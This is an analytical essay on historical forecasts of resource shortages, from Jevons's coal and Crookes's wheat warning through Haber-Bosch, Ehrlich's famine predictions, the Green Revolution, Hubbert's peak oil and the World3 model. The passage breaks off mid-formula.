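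Both the forecast growth rate and the claim that nothing could replace coal proved wrong. Britain now gets its electricity mainly from gas, nuclear power and renewables. One large offshore wind turbine at full output delivers more power than all the engines at Dowlais, though it still stops when there is no wind.

The forecast of relative decline was much more accurate. Jevons had written that other countries' coal output would eventually pass Britain's, and American output did so in 1899. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from about 23 per cent in 1880 to under 14 per cent in 1913. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) concludes that Jevons correctly foresaw the fate of British coal. His mechanism has some support too, because output per miner fell from the 1880s until the First World War, as one would expect if the easily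 mined seams were running out.

Crediting Jevons with foreseeing Britain's relative industrial decline is a little too generous. The United States and Germany had large populations and plenty of coal, and they would have reduced Britain's share of world industry even if British coal had stayed cheap. He also warned of more than a fall in rank, writing that "we cannot long progress as we are now doing" and that the country would face pressure of population and mass emigration when growth stopped. Instead, people in Britain became several times richer than they were in 1865 and now burn hardly any coal.

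### Crookes and the bread-eaters

In September 1898, William Crookes predicted a famine, or something close to one, in his presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Spectator compared the address with the prediction of a "great world coal-famine", which it wrongly attributed to Jevons. After 33 years, this was how people remembered Jevons.

In *Address of the President before the British Association*, Crookes counted 516.5 million people who lived on wheat bread in 1898, up from 371 million in 1871, mostly in Europe and in countries Europeans had settled. At 4.5 bushels a head, including seed, they needed 2,324 million bushels a year, but the last harvest had yielded 1,921 million. Stocks from earlier years had hidden most of the gap, and he believed those stocks were now exhausted.

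He then looked for spare land in each wheat-growing country. He thought the United States had no spare prairie left and would be importing wheat within a generation. He also thought Siberia was too cold, and that optimists had greatly exaggerated how much wheat Canada and Argentina could grow. In all, he allowed for 100 million more acres, which at the world's average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre would feed the growing number of bread-eaters until 1931.

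After that, farmers would have to grow more wheat on each acre, which meant giving it more nitrogen. Plants can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. They need fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen in a compound such as ammonia or nitrate. At the Rothamsted experimental farm, John Bennet Lawes and Henry Gilbert had grown wheat on one field for thirteen years without manure and harvested 11.9 bushels an acre. With 560 pounds of sodium nitrate an acre, plus other minerals, the field gave 36.4 bushels over the next thirteen years. Each extra bushel therefore took about 23 pounds of nitrate.

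Crookes wanted to raise the world's yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre on 163 million acres. That would take about 12 million tons of nitrate a year, on top of the 1.25 million the world was already using. The only large natural deposits lay in the desert of northern Chile. On a liberal estimate, they held enough for fifty years at a million tons a year, or about four years at the new rate.

He found each alternative too small or too uncertain. Gasworks recovered only a little ammonia from coal. The guano was nearly gone. Farmers couldn't rely on much more clover, because land turns barren if they sow it with clover too often. British towns flushed £16 million worth of fixed nitrogen into the sea every year, and nobody had found a practical way to recover it.

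Crookes's forecast was oddly limited to wheat. He didn't think Europeans could live well on maize or rice, and he warned that without more nitrogen "the great Caucasian race will cease to be foremost in the world". If people could change their diet, a shortage of wheat need not have meant a shortage of food.

### The remedy, and the year 1931

Crookes told his audience that "starvation may be averted through the laboratory". He proposed passing a strong electric current through air, which makes the nitrogen burn, and turning the product into nitrate. He calculated from a small experiment by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The ton would cost £26 with electricity from steam engines, but no more than £5 at the price of electricity from the new hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls. Chilean nitrate sold for £7 10s a ton.

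He added, wrongly, that Niagara alone could power the production of all 12 million tons. By his own figures, that would have taken 168 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 19 gigawatts of continuous power. The power stations on both sides of the falls today can produce less than 5 gigawatts combined.

Crookes's alarm met with doubt at once. Lawes and Gilbert, whose experiments he had relied on, didn't share it, and the harvest of 1898 was very large. In 1899 Crookes published an expanded version of the address, with an answer to his critics, as *The Wheat Problem*.

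In 1931 there was so much wheat that the price collapsed. Farmers on the Canadian prairies, whose potential William Crookes had played down, had helped expand Canada's wheat fields to more than 20 million acres, partly by sowing new varieties that ripened before the frost. Americans were eating less flour per head than in 1898, and the United States was still exporting wheat. Chile hadn't run out of nitrate either. *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922), a textbook, reports that producers there had improved their extraction methods and that coke makers were recovering ammonia they had previously wasted.

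Chemists had learned to fix nitrogen on a large scale well before 1931, but most of the new prairie wheat grew without synthetic nitrogen. The absence of a wheat shortage in 1931 is therefore weak evidence that chemistry prevented one. The evidence is much stronger after 1950, when there was less new land to plough, populations were growing faster than Crookes had imagined, and farmers were using large amounts of synthetic nitrogen.

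### How to make ammonia from air

The method that won was not the one Crookes had described. Fritz Haber, a German chemist at Karlsruhe, combined nitrogen directly with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Ammonia is hard to make this way because the reaction also runs in reverse, as the double arrow shows. The two atoms in a nitrogen molecule are bound so tightly that the reaction is extremely slow unless the gases are hot, but heat also makes ammonia break up again. In Haber's first experiments, at about 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure, only about one part in ten thousand of the gas became ammonia.

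High pressure helps, because four molecules of gas turn into two, which take up less room. A catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, allows the gases to react at a lower temperature, where more of the ammonia survives. EBSCO, a reference publisher, gives the practical conditions as about 200 atmospheres and no more than 500 °C. Even then most of the gas passes through unchanged, so Haber sent it round again. In its early industrial form the process went like this:

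1. Workers passed steam over red-hot coke to make hydrogen, and took nitrogen from the air.
2. They removed impurities, such as carbon monoxide and sulphur, that would have ruined the catalyst.
3. They compressed and heated the mixture and passed it over the catalyst, where some of it became ammonia.
4. They cooled the gas until the ammonia turned liquid, and drained it off.
5. They returned the remaining nitrogen and hydrogen to the catalyst, along with fresh gas.

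Haber approached the chemical company BASF in 1908, according to Bosch's Nobel lecture (1932). In the summer of 1909, Haber and his British colleague Robert Le Rossignol demonstrated their apparatus. The online summary *haberbosch process* (2018) gives its output as about 125 millilitres of ammonia an hour, which is about 2 kilograms a day.

Carl Bosch, the BASF engineer who had to scale up Haber's process, faced two main problems. The first was that Haber's best catalyst, osmium, was so rare that the world's stock would hardly have filled a few reactors. Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch ran thousands of tests and found that iron with small amounts of other oxides worked nearly as well. The second was that hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into the reactors' steel and made it brittle. The first reactors burst within days. Bosch gave them a soft iron lining and drilled small holes in the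 outer steel to let the hydrogen escape. BASF opened its plant at Oppau in 1913. According to *haberbosch process*, the plant was making 20 tonnes a day the following year. This was about ten thousand times the rate of Haber's demonstration.

Estimates of how many people now depend on this process range from about 30 to 50 per cent of humanity, or 2.5 to 4 billion people. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the share at 48 per cent for 2008. Researchers calculate these figures by estimating how much food farmers could grow without synthetic nitrogen and how many people it would feed. The result depends on diet. If people ate much less meat, the grain now fed to animals could feed many more of them, so not everyone counted as dependent on the process would necessarily starve without it.

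### Did the warning start the search?

Crookes is a good candidate for a forecaster whose warning helped prevent the harm. In 1905 the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro began making nitrate with electric arcs and cheap hydropower, much as he had proposed. Hydro's *1900*, a page of company history, credits his speech with fuelling the worry about food. Hydro switched to ammonia in the late 1920s because it took far less energy. In *Award ceremony speech*, Ekstrand (1920) explained Haber's Nobel Prize by the need for more fertiliser.

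But Crookes himself told his audience that people had been trying to fix nitrogen "for years past", and that some of their processes had partly succeeded. The preface to *The Nitrogen Industry* says that the subject had attracted very little general attention twenty years earlier, only a few years after the speech. That makes it less likely that his warning mobilised an industry.

Haber had his own reasons for working on ammonia synthesis. A Viennese firm had asked him in 1904 whether it was possible. The encyclopedia entry *Haber, Fritz* stresses his interest in the thermodynamics of gases, then a new field, and the attraction of a problem that the eminent chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had failed to solve. In 1907 his rival Walther Nernst publicly criticised his measurements. Haber felt humiliated and went back to the laboratory with Le Rossignol. Nernst gave up on the process as impractical.

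BASF wanted to sell fertiliser, and a German product would replace an expensive import from Chile. Germany also had a military reason to make its own nitrates, which go into explosives as well as fertiliser, because the British navy could cut it off from South America. The navy did so in 1914. The German government then paid for a rapid expansion of the industry, and synthetic nitrogen kept the army supplied with shells before it fed very many people.

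Crookes probably made the problem more prominent and may have brought some money and talent to it. Someone would very likely have synthesised ammonia without him, given how many people stood to profit. The harm he described was real enough, and people acted to prevent it, but most of them did so for reasons other than his warning.

### Two attitudes to invention

Jevons took technical progress into account and expected steam engines to become two or three times as efficient within a century. But he assumed that invention could increase the demand for coal, not that it could provide a better source of energy. The remedies he discussed were financial and moral. He wanted the country to pay off its national debt while it was still rich, and Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* recounts how John Stuart Mill took up the idea in the House of Commons in 1866.

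Crookes treated the shortage as a research problem. He asked what would happen if methods stayed the same, and used the answer to set chemists a target of about 12 million tons a year at less than £7 10s a ton. He was wrong about the date, the land and the electricity at Niagara. The target was still useful because anyone could try to meet it by any method, and Haber and Bosch met it with one Crookes hadn't mentioned.

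Crookes had an easier problem than Jevons. Air is mostly nitrogen, which crops only need in another form, so the obstacle was the cost of converting it. Jevons was right that energy has to come from some natural source, and in 1865 he could see none that matched coal. Even the Oppau ammonia plant depended on coal for both its hydrogen and its heat.

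## Why did the famines forecast for the 1970s not come?

By the 1960s chemical companies could make nitrogen fertiliser cheaply, but most Asian farmers could gain little from it, because their tall wheat and rice fell over when heavily fertilised. India relied on American grain when harvests were poor. Two American books, published in 1967 and 1968, forecast famines that no amount of American grain could prevent.

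### The predictions and the scenarios

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a former diplomat, argued that the populations of poor countries were growing fast while their farming stood still. They predicted that by 1975 several of these countries would face famine, and the United States would have to choose which to feed.

The Paddock brothers took their method from military triage, in which army doctors with too many casualties set aside the men who will die anyway and those who will live without help, and treat the rest. Partridge (1980), in *On the Survival of People and Nations*, reprints the passage in which they applied this to countries and wrote that sending food to the hopeless ones was "to throw sand in the ocean". S. D. S. (1968), in *Book Review*, listed their examples. They considered Haiti, Egypt and India, which had about 500 million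 people, hopeless. They expected Libya and Gambia to manage alone, and thought Tunisia and Pakistan should get food.

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) forecast hundreds of millions of deaths from starvation in its prologue. The first chapter, in the revised text of 1971, forecast that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in every year of the 1970s. Ehrlich called this "a mere handful" compared with the numbers who would be starving before the end of the century. A few pages later, he admitted that the scale was hard to guess but insisted that "there will be famines".

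Ehrlich predicted that at least ten million people would starve to death in each year of the 1970s, but he also cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million were already starving to death each year. Estimates like these include children whom hunger has weakened and who then die of measles or diarrhoea. Health researchers now link nearly half of all deaths of young children to undernutrition, so on that broad count ten million a year may not have been wildly wrong for 1970. But it wasn't a forecast of anything new. Events could refute only his claims that large famines were coming and that the world's death rate would rise substantially.

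Ehrlich offered the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* as "possibilities, not predictions", according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, so it is unfair to count them as failed predictions, as readers often do. They included food rationing in the United States, an ice age in Kansas and an uncontrollable fever that spread around the world. Calling them possibilities doesn't excuse everything, though, because as many as half a billion people starved in even the most hopeful scenario, and Ehrlich challenged his readers to come up with a more optimistic one.

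### Why short plants yield more

More nitrogen makes wheat produce more grain, but it also made the old varieties grow taller. Long stems with heavy heads fall over in wind or rain, which farmers call lodging, and much of the grain then rots or gets left in the field. Farmers with tall wheat therefore gained little from using more than a small dose of fertiliser.

Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico for the Rockefeller Foundation, spent the late 1940s breeding wheat that could resist a fungal disease called rust. In the mid-1950s he began shortening the stem, using genes from a Japanese variety that make the plant respond less to its own growth hormone. A short, stiff stem can hold up a heavy head of grain. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, add that the plant also puts less of its energy into stalk and leaves and more into grain. Borlaug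 grew two generations a year at sites in Mexico with different day lengths, which saved time and happened to select plants that would ripen almost anywhere.

Rice breeders did much the same at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which opened in 1960. In 1962 they crossed a tall Indonesian rice with a short one from Taiwan, and one of the offspring gave rise to IR8, the first of the new rices to spread widely. The scale of the work was new to the tropics. Gollin and colleagues report that the institute's breeders averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years, while India's national rice programme had been making a few dozen a year.

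The seed needed water too, since fertiliser does little for a crop that is short of it. The new wheat did best in places like Punjab, where farmers had canals or could sink wells, and could use pumps to water their fields when the plants needed it. The new varieties also ripened sooner, so many farmers could grow wheat in winter and rice in summer on the same land.

Farmers had to pay for all this before the harvest, and a very good harvest can make prices collapse. In 1965 the Indian government set up a corporation to buy grain and a commission to advise on prices, and it promised to buy wheat at a minimum price. Farmers could then borrow for fertiliser with less fear that a glut would bankrupt them.

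Figures from India's agriculture ministry show what followed:

| Crop year | Area under wheat (million hectares) | Yield (tonnes a hectare) | Output (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | 13.4 | 0.91 | 12.3 |
| 1965–66 | 12.6 | 0.83 | 10.4 |
| 1967–68 | 15.0 | 1.10 | 16.5 |
| 1970–71 | 18.2 | 1.31 | 23.8 |
| 1999–2000 | 27.5 | 2.78 | 76.4 |

The monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, so measuring from those years exaggerates the gains from the new wheat. But output almost doubled even in the six years after the good crop of 1964–65. Farmers sowed about a third more land with wheat and got about 40 per cent more from each hectare. Ehrlich's book went on sale in May 1968, while they were bringing in a record harvest, so large that some local officials closed schools to store grain in them.

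Ehrlich and the Paddocks knew about the new seeds. Ehrlich wrote in the revised edition that even the people most involved thought they could gain "only a decade or two". Partridge quotes the Paddocks as saying of Borlaug's work in Pakistan that "the overall progress is assured". Yet they considered India beyond help, although it had released short Mexican wheats in 1965, at about the same time as Pakistan.

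Their advice would have been disastrous if the United States had taken it at once. According to Ehrlich, the country sent India nine million tons of wheat in 1966, a quarter of its crop. If it had stopped, a great many Indians might have died in the two or three years before the new wheat was ready, and the forecast would have seemed correct. Partridge objected in 1980 that a country isn't like a patient, because its government and policies can change, and he concluded that no country should be classed as hopeless. Even he assumed that the world would soon have far more hungry people than it could feed.

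### Measuring the effect of the seed

Irrigation, fertiliser, roads and schools were spreading in the same years, so the rise in yields doesn't show how much improved seed contributed. Gollin and colleagues estimated that contribution using differences in when breeders released improved varieties of each crop. Improved wheat and rice came first, in 1965, and maize soon after, while farmers who grew sorghum, millet or barley got few improved varieties until the 1980s.

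The study covers 90 developing countries and has two steps:

1. The researchers compared the yield of each crop after its release date with the yields of other crops in the same country and year. A good monsoon or cheaper tractors help every crop, so the comparison cancels them out. They also checked that the yields had not already been diverging before the release.
2. They used the mix of crops that each country grew before 1965 to work out how much it stood to gain, and when. A country that grew rice gained early and a lot, and one that grew cassava gained late and little. They then compared how incomes and populations changed in countries with large and small expected gains.

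"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" found that the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. Introducing them ten years later would have left income per person in the developing world 17 per cent lower in 2010. It would also have left 223 million more people to feed, because higher yields led to fewer births, the opposite of what Malthus had predicted.

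Where a government guaranteed the price of wheat and rice but not of lentils, as India largely did, farmers had a reason to spend more on growing wheat and rice, so the method may overstate the effect of the seed. Even a gain of 44 per cent can't account for most of the additional food, because the population of developing countries more than doubled over those 45 years. Much of the rest came from more fertiliser, irrigation and land.

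### The famines that did happen

Ehrlich's minimum forecast comes to 100 million deaths over the 1970s. Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* cites Our World in Data figures showing that famines often killed more than 10 million people a decade up to the 1960s and have killed about one to two million a decade since. The toll for the 1970s may have been higher, because estimates for individual famines vary enormously. For Bangladesh in 1974, the government counted 27,000 deaths, while independent estimates go as high as 1.5 million. Even the high estimates for every famine of the decade add up to a few million.

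These totals are rough. Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025) leaves out famines that killed fewer than 100,000 people, and *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (Herre, Samborska and colleagues, 2017) spreads the deaths in most famines evenly over the years they lasted. Neither choice could cause the totals to miss tens of millions of deaths.

For a while in the mid-1970s the forecasts, including the one in *Famine 1975!*, seemed to be coming true. Bad harvests and huge Soviet grain purchases had driven up world prices. Time described famine as "rampant" in Ethiopia and the Sahel, and warned that one poor harvest could bring massive hunger to India. In March 1975 NZPA-Reuter reported that some American academics wanted rich countries to give up on feeding the poorest ones (*‘Leave poorest to starve’ argued*). *The geopolitics of bare life in 1970s’ Bangladesh*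 (2021) argues that the idea of triage influenced how foreign governments and aid agencies saw Bangladesh, although others felt an impulse to help.

Yet the famine in Bangladesh doesn't fit the Paddocks' explanation very well. The economist Amartya Sen found that the country had more grain per head in 1974 than in 1973 or 1975. Floods had put farm labourers out of work just as the price of rice rose sharply, and they could no longer afford to eat. The United States also held up food aid that year because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba. Population growth may have contributed, since a country with fewer people might have been richer and coped better, but the immediate causes were lost wages, high prices and politics.

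War and government policy account for even more of the deaths elsewhere. In Ethiopia, Haile Selassie's government hid the famine of 1973 instead of asking for help. Cambodians starved under the Khmer Rouge and again after the Vietnamese invasion. A London Review of Books review of William Shawcross's history of the Cambodian famine and the relief effort treats the famine as part of the aftermath of the wars in Indochina. The deadliest famine on record, in China from 1958 to 1962, followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, when officials seized grain from villages that had none to spare.

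According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, new famines have kept breaking out over the past 150 years, and much of the improvement is therefore that each one kills fewer people. Alex de Waal, a researcher quoted by Our World in Data, calls the decline "one of the great unacknowledged triumphs of our lifetime" and thinks that whether it continues depends largely on war. Experts working with the UN confirmed famine in part of Sudan in 2024 and in Gaza in 2025, and both places were at war.

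### Births

Ehrlich's famine forecast failed almost entirely because he was wrong about food. He was right about how fast the population would grow in the 1970s. He assumed about 3.5 billion people growing by 2 per cent a year, which gives roughly 4.5 billion by 1980, and the actual figure was a little over 4.4 billion.

Ehrlich was also wrong about births. He wrote that there was "no sign" of a demographic transition in the poor countries, but birth rates were already falling in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, and the growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s. He wrote that if the trend of 1966 continued, Costa Rica would have twice as many people to feed by 1983, and he asked how its doctors would keep the death rate down once food ran short. By 1983 the population had grown by about 60 per cent, and the death rate had fallen from nearly nine per thousand to about four.

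Women worldwide had about five children each on average in the late 1960s and now have about 2.2. In 2024 the UN projected that the world's population, then 8.2 billion, would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Its 2025 report on food security estimated that about 673 million people were hungry in 2024. That was a somewhat larger share of humanity than before the Covid-19 pandemic, but far smaller than Ehrlich thought possible with so many people.

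### Sterilisation in India

In June 1975 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no office, made sterilisation one of his causes. The central government set targets for the states, and the states passed them down to officials, teachers and policemen, who could lose pay for missing them. Men who refused could lose a ration card, a licence or a job, and in some villages the police rounded them up.

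Doctors sterilised more than eight million people, most of them men, in the year to March 1977, about three times as many as the year before. An official inquiry later counted more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations and hundreds of complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised. The sterilisations contributed to Gandhi's defeat in the March 1977 election.

Several writers hold *The Population Bomb* partly responsible for coercive population policies. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (*Nature*), says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged India's sterilisations and China's one-child policy. Anne Ehrlich co-wrote the book, although the cover named only her husband. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* goes further, saying that the book "triggered a wave of repression around the world". Breakthrough Journal describes Ehrlich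 as "inspiring" the one-child policy and attributes an estimated 20 million missing girls to that policy.

Ehrlich's prologue called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". When an Indian minister suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and should have sent helicopters and surgical instruments, calling this "coercion in a good cause".

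But that passage also shows that the idea was already circulating in the Indian government. India had started a national family planning programme in 1952, and some states were paying people to undergo sterilisation before Ehrlich wrote about the subject. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), traces the campaigns to a network of foundations, aid agencies and officials active since the 1950s. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found a different channel in China, where the missile scientist Song Jian, who helped to design the one-child policy, had picked up European population modelling in the tradition of *The Limits to Growth*.

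The one-child policy doesn't account for all 20 million missing girls, since parents in South Korea and India also aborted girls without such a rule. Ehrlich's book probably made coercion more respectable abroad and may have made donors slower to object when India used it, but the evidence doesn't show that the book triggered coercion.

It's hard to argue that the coercion was needed. China's fertility fell from nearly six children per woman to under three in the decade before the one-child policy, although officials put heavy pressure on couples then too. Bangladesh, which the triage advocates of 1975 had thought hopeless, reduced its fertility from nearly seven children per woman to a little over two, mainly by sending women door to door with contraceptives and advice.

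### "Early, not wrong"

In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) maintained that the original book's basic message was even more important than it had been forty years earlier. They regretted the scenarios, which critics kept quoting as forecasts. They also replied that famines had occurred, and that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. That figure again covers more than famine deaths. It averages about 7 million deaths a year, fewer than the 10 to 20 million Ehrlich had cited for the late 1960s, even though the world's population had nearly doubled.

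In 2023 Ehrlich said that he had made mistakes "but no basic ones", a remark Breakthrough Journal quotes in criticising him. He died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026), a collection by an environmental group he had founded, includes an essay by Elisabeth Robson whose title describes him as "early, not wrong". She argues that he understood the limits to growth but underestimated how far people would go, and how much they would destroy, to postpone them. In another tribute, Mike Hamilton concedes the dates and the specific predictions but says Ehrlich was right about "a growing human enterprise and a finite biosphere".

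These defences replace the original forecast with a different one. Ehrlich predicted that people would starve because farmers couldn't grow enough food. His defenders say that farmers grew enough by using up soil, water and wild land, which harms other species now and will harm people later. That may be true, and the loss of species is real, but it's a new claim that needs its own evidence and its own date. The famines can't be that evidence, because they didn't happen. In a paper published the week he died, Ehrlich and his co-authors argued that the Earth can sustain only 2.5 billion people. It has supported more than that since about 1950, so whether they are right depends on how long the Earth must support a population to count as sustaining it.

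Ehrlich's critics also go too far. In 1971, Ehrlich and the environmental scientist John Holdren proposed that environmental damage equals population times consumption per person times a factor for technology. Dorling objects that the first two terms multiply to total consumption, so damage "has nothing to do with population numbers". The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because total consumption still depends on the number of people. Dorling also mentions the bet that Ehrlich lost on the price of five metals, and acknowledges that Ehrlich's book helped make contraception more widely available.

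The best defence of Ehrlich, that he helped to prevent the famines he predicted, fails for the 1970s. Fewer births after 1968 could have made little difference to the demand for food by 1975, because most of the people who would need food had already been born. The crop research was much older than either book, and Indian farmers had already planted the wheat it produced by the time Ehrlich told his readers that the battle to feed humanity was over. Gollin and colleagues attribute the research to humanitarian concern and to American fears that hungry peasants would turn to communism, and they note that the money went to countries that seemed at risk of famine. Earlier, less famous warnings may therefore deserve some of the credit.

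## When can innovation be relied on to relieve a shortage?

The American economist Julian Simon, Ehrlich's most persistent critic, thought the success of India's wheat growers was more than luck. He believed that shortages of almost every kind bring about their own remedy, and in 1980 he bet Ehrlich money on it.

### Why Simon expected shortages to end

In *Resources and Population*, a 1996 article for physicists, Simon described how growing populations and incomes increase demand for a resource and raise its price. The higher price makes it worthwhile to search for new deposits and substitutes. "Most seekers fail, but eventually some succeed", he wrote, and supply recovers. A higher price also gives everyone a reason to use less in the meantime.

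Simon went further and claimed that the discoveries leave humanity better off than if the shortage had never occurred. This is harder to defend, because the people who enjoy the cheaper substitute may not be the ones who went without while others looked for it.

Economists call the middle of this chain induced innovation, meaning invention directed at a scarce resource because its price or a public warning makes the effort worthwhile. John Hicks suggested the idea in 1932, and later researchers have found good evidence for it. During the American Civil War, for example, the Union navy blockaded southern ports and British mills lost most of their cotton. Indian cotton was still available but was dirtier and harder to prepare for spinning. The economic historian Walker Hanlon searched British patent records and found a burst of inventions in machines for cleaning and preparing cotton, the steps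 where Indian fibre caused the most trouble.

David Popp studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that when energy prices rose, inventors patented more ways to save energy or replace fossil fuels. More than half of the effect came within five years. But a patented idea can take much longer to change what fuels people burn.

Research to relieve a shortage sometimes starts without the incentive of a high price. Poor farmers can't pay for decades of plant breeding, however badly they need it, so a foundation paid for Borlaug's work on wheat.

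### Hubbert's curve

Oil is a hard test of Simon's theory because it takes millions of years to form. In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US oil output would soon peak.

*Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) begins with the growth of American crude oil output, which rose by 7.9 per cent a year between 1880 and 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Growth had slowed since then, but the country had still produced half of all its oil to date in the previous sixteen years.

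He then used two facts about any finite resource. The first is that output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. The second comes from calculus. If Q is the total produced so far and P is the output per year, then

P = dQ/dt

and the area under a graph of yearly output equals the total that people will ever extract. Hubbert put that total at 150 billion barrels for the United States, and companies had already pumped 52.5 billion. Since output was still rising, the curve could not climb for much longer and still leave enough area for a gradual decline. He placed the peak at about 1965. He also tried a total of 200 billion barrels, which moved the peak only to about 1970.

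Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, points out that Hubbert drew these curves by hand. Later he based them on the logistic equation, which produces the symmetrical bell shape that now carries his name:

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

Here U is the total that people will ever extract and k is the growth rate at the start. While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows by nearly k each year. As Q approaches U, the bracket shrinks towards zero and so does output. Output peaks when half of the total oil has been extracted.

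With Hubbert's figures for 1956 and output of 2.42 billion barrels the year before, this equation gives a peak in about 1965 if U is 150 billion barrels and about 1972 if U is 200 billion. A third more oil therefore delays the peak by about seven years. Jevons had found the same thing with coal.

American output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year, or about 9.6 million a day. It then declined until 2008, apart from a few years when new oil from Alaska pushed it up again. Hubbert became famous, although the correct date came from his higher estimate, not the one he thought most likely.

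His forecast for the world was much less accurate. He expected world output to peak in about 2000 at two and a half times its 1956 level, but it had already more than tripled by 1977.

### From the 1970 peak to a new record

American oil output started to rise again in 2009 and passed its 1970 peak in 2018. Companies had learned to get oil out of shale, a rock so dense that oil hardly flows through it. They drill down to the shale and then sideways along it, and pump in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the rock and the sand holds the cracks open. Deming calculates that output in 2019 was more than 13 times what Hubbert's main curve implied for that year. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels in total, well beyond Hubbert's higher figure.

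Hubbert counted only the oil that companies could extract with the methods of his day. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* defends him on this ground and adds that he never said the country was running out of oil. He expected better methods to slow the decline after the peak, but not to delay the peak much.

Deming thinks the method never had any predictive value, because Hubbert had admitted that output could pass through "one or several maxima". In Illinois, output had already peaked soon after 1905, declined for decades, and then reached a much higher peak in 1940 after prospectors began using seismographs. This was a good reason for caution, but Deming exaggerates. A forecast is better than most if it gets the peak right and output then declines for 38 years. Its weakness is that U depends on technology, and the curve can't show when the technology will change.

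Simon's chain did work for American oil, but output took 48 years to reach a new record. In the meantime, US oil imports nearly doubled in the early 1970s, to 6.2 million barrels a day, and in October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to the country. The US government also weakened the chain by controlling oil prices from 1971 to 1981, which reduced what drillers earned from the oil they found and gave motorists less reason to save petrol.

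The search for a way to extract shale gas was also slow. George Mitchell's company drilled its first well in the Barnett Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation in Texas, in 1981, but did not find a cheap way to fracture the rock until the late 1990s. Government research and tax credits helped sustain such efforts. Oil companies adopted the technique when oil prices rose sharply in the 2000s.

Now that the technique exists, output responds to price much faster. In January 2026 the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, expected American oil to sell for $52 a barrel that year and output to slip to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027 (EIA, 2026). By July, after disruption in the Middle East had pushed prices up, it expected $88 a barrel in 2026 and output of 14.2 million barrels a day in 2027 (EIA, *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country*, 2026).

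The price forecast had risen by about 70 per cent and the output forecast by about 7 per cent. The forecast for output in 2026 had barely moved, because companies need time to drill new wells. Price accounted for only part of the change, since wells were also becoming more productive and the agency had introduced a new forecasting model in March.

American wells produced a record 14.088 million barrels of oil a day in the week ending 27 November 2026, according to official figures in Report.az's *US oil production hits record 14.088 million barrels per day* (2026). That is nearly 50% more than in 1970. But much of this output depends on a good price. In the two main parts of the Permian Basin, the largest American oil region, executives said they needed $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026).

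### How World3 works

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model called World3 to try to simulate the whole world economy, whereas Hubbert had studied one resource at a time. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens described the work in *The Limits to Growth*, which they wrote for the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen, officials and scientists.

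World3 consists of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which change them. The main stocks are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. The computer works out each stock from its value a moment earlier. For resources the rule is:

resources left = resources left before − (population × resource use per person)

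Some of the links form loops. More capital makes more goods, and people invest part of those goods in still more capital, so industry grows exponentially. A larger population has more children, so it also grows exponentially. Other loops hold growth back. For example, if food per person falls, the death rate goes up.

The loop that ends growth in the main simulation runs through resources. As the best deposits run out, industry must use a larger share of its capital just to obtain raw materials:

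| Original resources left | Share of industrial capital needed to obtain them |
|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 70% |

For a long time this takes up almost no output, but then it suddenly takes up so much that too little remains to replace machines as they wear out. The stock of capital shrinks, which reduces output further. Farms get less fertiliser and machinery, so food production falls and more people die.

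*The Limits to Growth* calls this simulation the standard run. The run assumes that people keep behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970, and that in 1900 the world had enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. The time axis of the published graph is deliberately vague, because the modellers trusted the shape of the curves more than the dates. Later researchers read the dates off the model and found that industrial output per person starts to fall in about 2015 and population in about 2030.

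When *The Limits to Growth* doubled the resources in its model, industry grew for longer, but pollution then caused a collapse. The book concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072.

Critics often claim that the book predicted the end of oil by 1992. This comes from a table that showed how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. If reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, they last

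ln(1 + rs) / r

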